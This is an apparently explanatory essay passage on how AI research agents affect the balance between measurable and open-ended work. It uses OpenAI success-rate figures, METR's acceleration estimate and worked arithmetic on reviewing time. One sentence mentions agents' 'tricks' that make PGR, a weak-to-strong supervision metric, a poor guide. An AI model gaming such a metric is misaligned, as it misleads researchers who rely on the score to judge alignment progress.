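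In OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' tasks, agents' success rates don't divide simply between checkable and open-ended work. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. People can test such code fairly easily by measuring whether it works and how fast it is, so something other than ease of checking must explain much of the difference.

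The agents also improved on longer tasks. They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. But these rates may leave out some of the work most relevant here. OpenAI measured success rates in September with an AI classifier and included only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. Tasks with no clear outcome, such as choosing a research direction, were probably excluded.

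The September report also sorted agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. Researchers may prefer to plan for themselves, agents may be bad at planning, or plans may simply be short, since OpenAI measured output by the amount of text. These explanations could all be true even if researchers still work on open-ended problems as much as before. Showing a drift in research would require tracking which questions people choose over several years.

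A drift toward measurable work would do the most harm if people treated an easy measure as the answer to a harder question. PGR measures how well a strong model learns from a weak one on a particular dataset. The harder question is whether people could supervise a system much smarter than themselves, and the agents' tricks show how poor a guide PGR can be to the answer. Anthropic notes that alignment research often involves fuzzier problems than capabilities research. If AI mainly speeds up measurable work, capabilities could therefore advance faster than alignment even if people value both equally.

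### What experts do with the time they save

Faster checks on one kind of work can also give experts more time for another. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that their agents can let researchers spend less time on well-specified problems and more on the vaguer ones that most need human judgment.

The gain could be much larger than the reviewers calculated, because AI also saves researchers the time they spend producing results. Suppose each of ten researchers spends 30 hours a week writing code and running experiments, and 10 hours judging results. If agents take over all the coding and experiments, the group can spend 400 hours a week judging instead of 100, so it could check four times as many results. But if the agents also produce ten times as many results, the share the group can check falls to 40% of its former level.

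OpenAI gives a small example of experts moving to other work. Several of its teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell as agents got better at fixing these problems, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. But over the six months before the September report, more than half of agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention.

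In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI companies should be among the first to notice if a shortage of reviewing time were already slowing research badly, so this is good evidence that slow checks don't yet limit progress on capabilities. It is weaker evidence about alignment or scientific explanations, because a company can measure a model's benchmark score without knowing why the model improved.

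Quick checks also save time by removing faulty papers early. Suppose half of the papers sent to the team with 400 hours have an error in the lemma, code or reported accuracy. If the team does all six checks on every paper, it finishes 8.2 a week, and about four of those have errors that the quick checks alone would have found. If it does the quick checks first and stops when a paper fails, it can handle 15.4 papers a week and fully review 7.7 of them. If programs do the quick checks, the number of full reviews rises to 8.9.

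Most of this gain comes from doing the checks in a sensible order, which people can do without AI. Automation still helps when many more papers arrive. With 100 a week, programs could reject the 50 faulty ones using almost none of the team's time, but the team could examine the baseline, design and explanation in only about nine of the rest.
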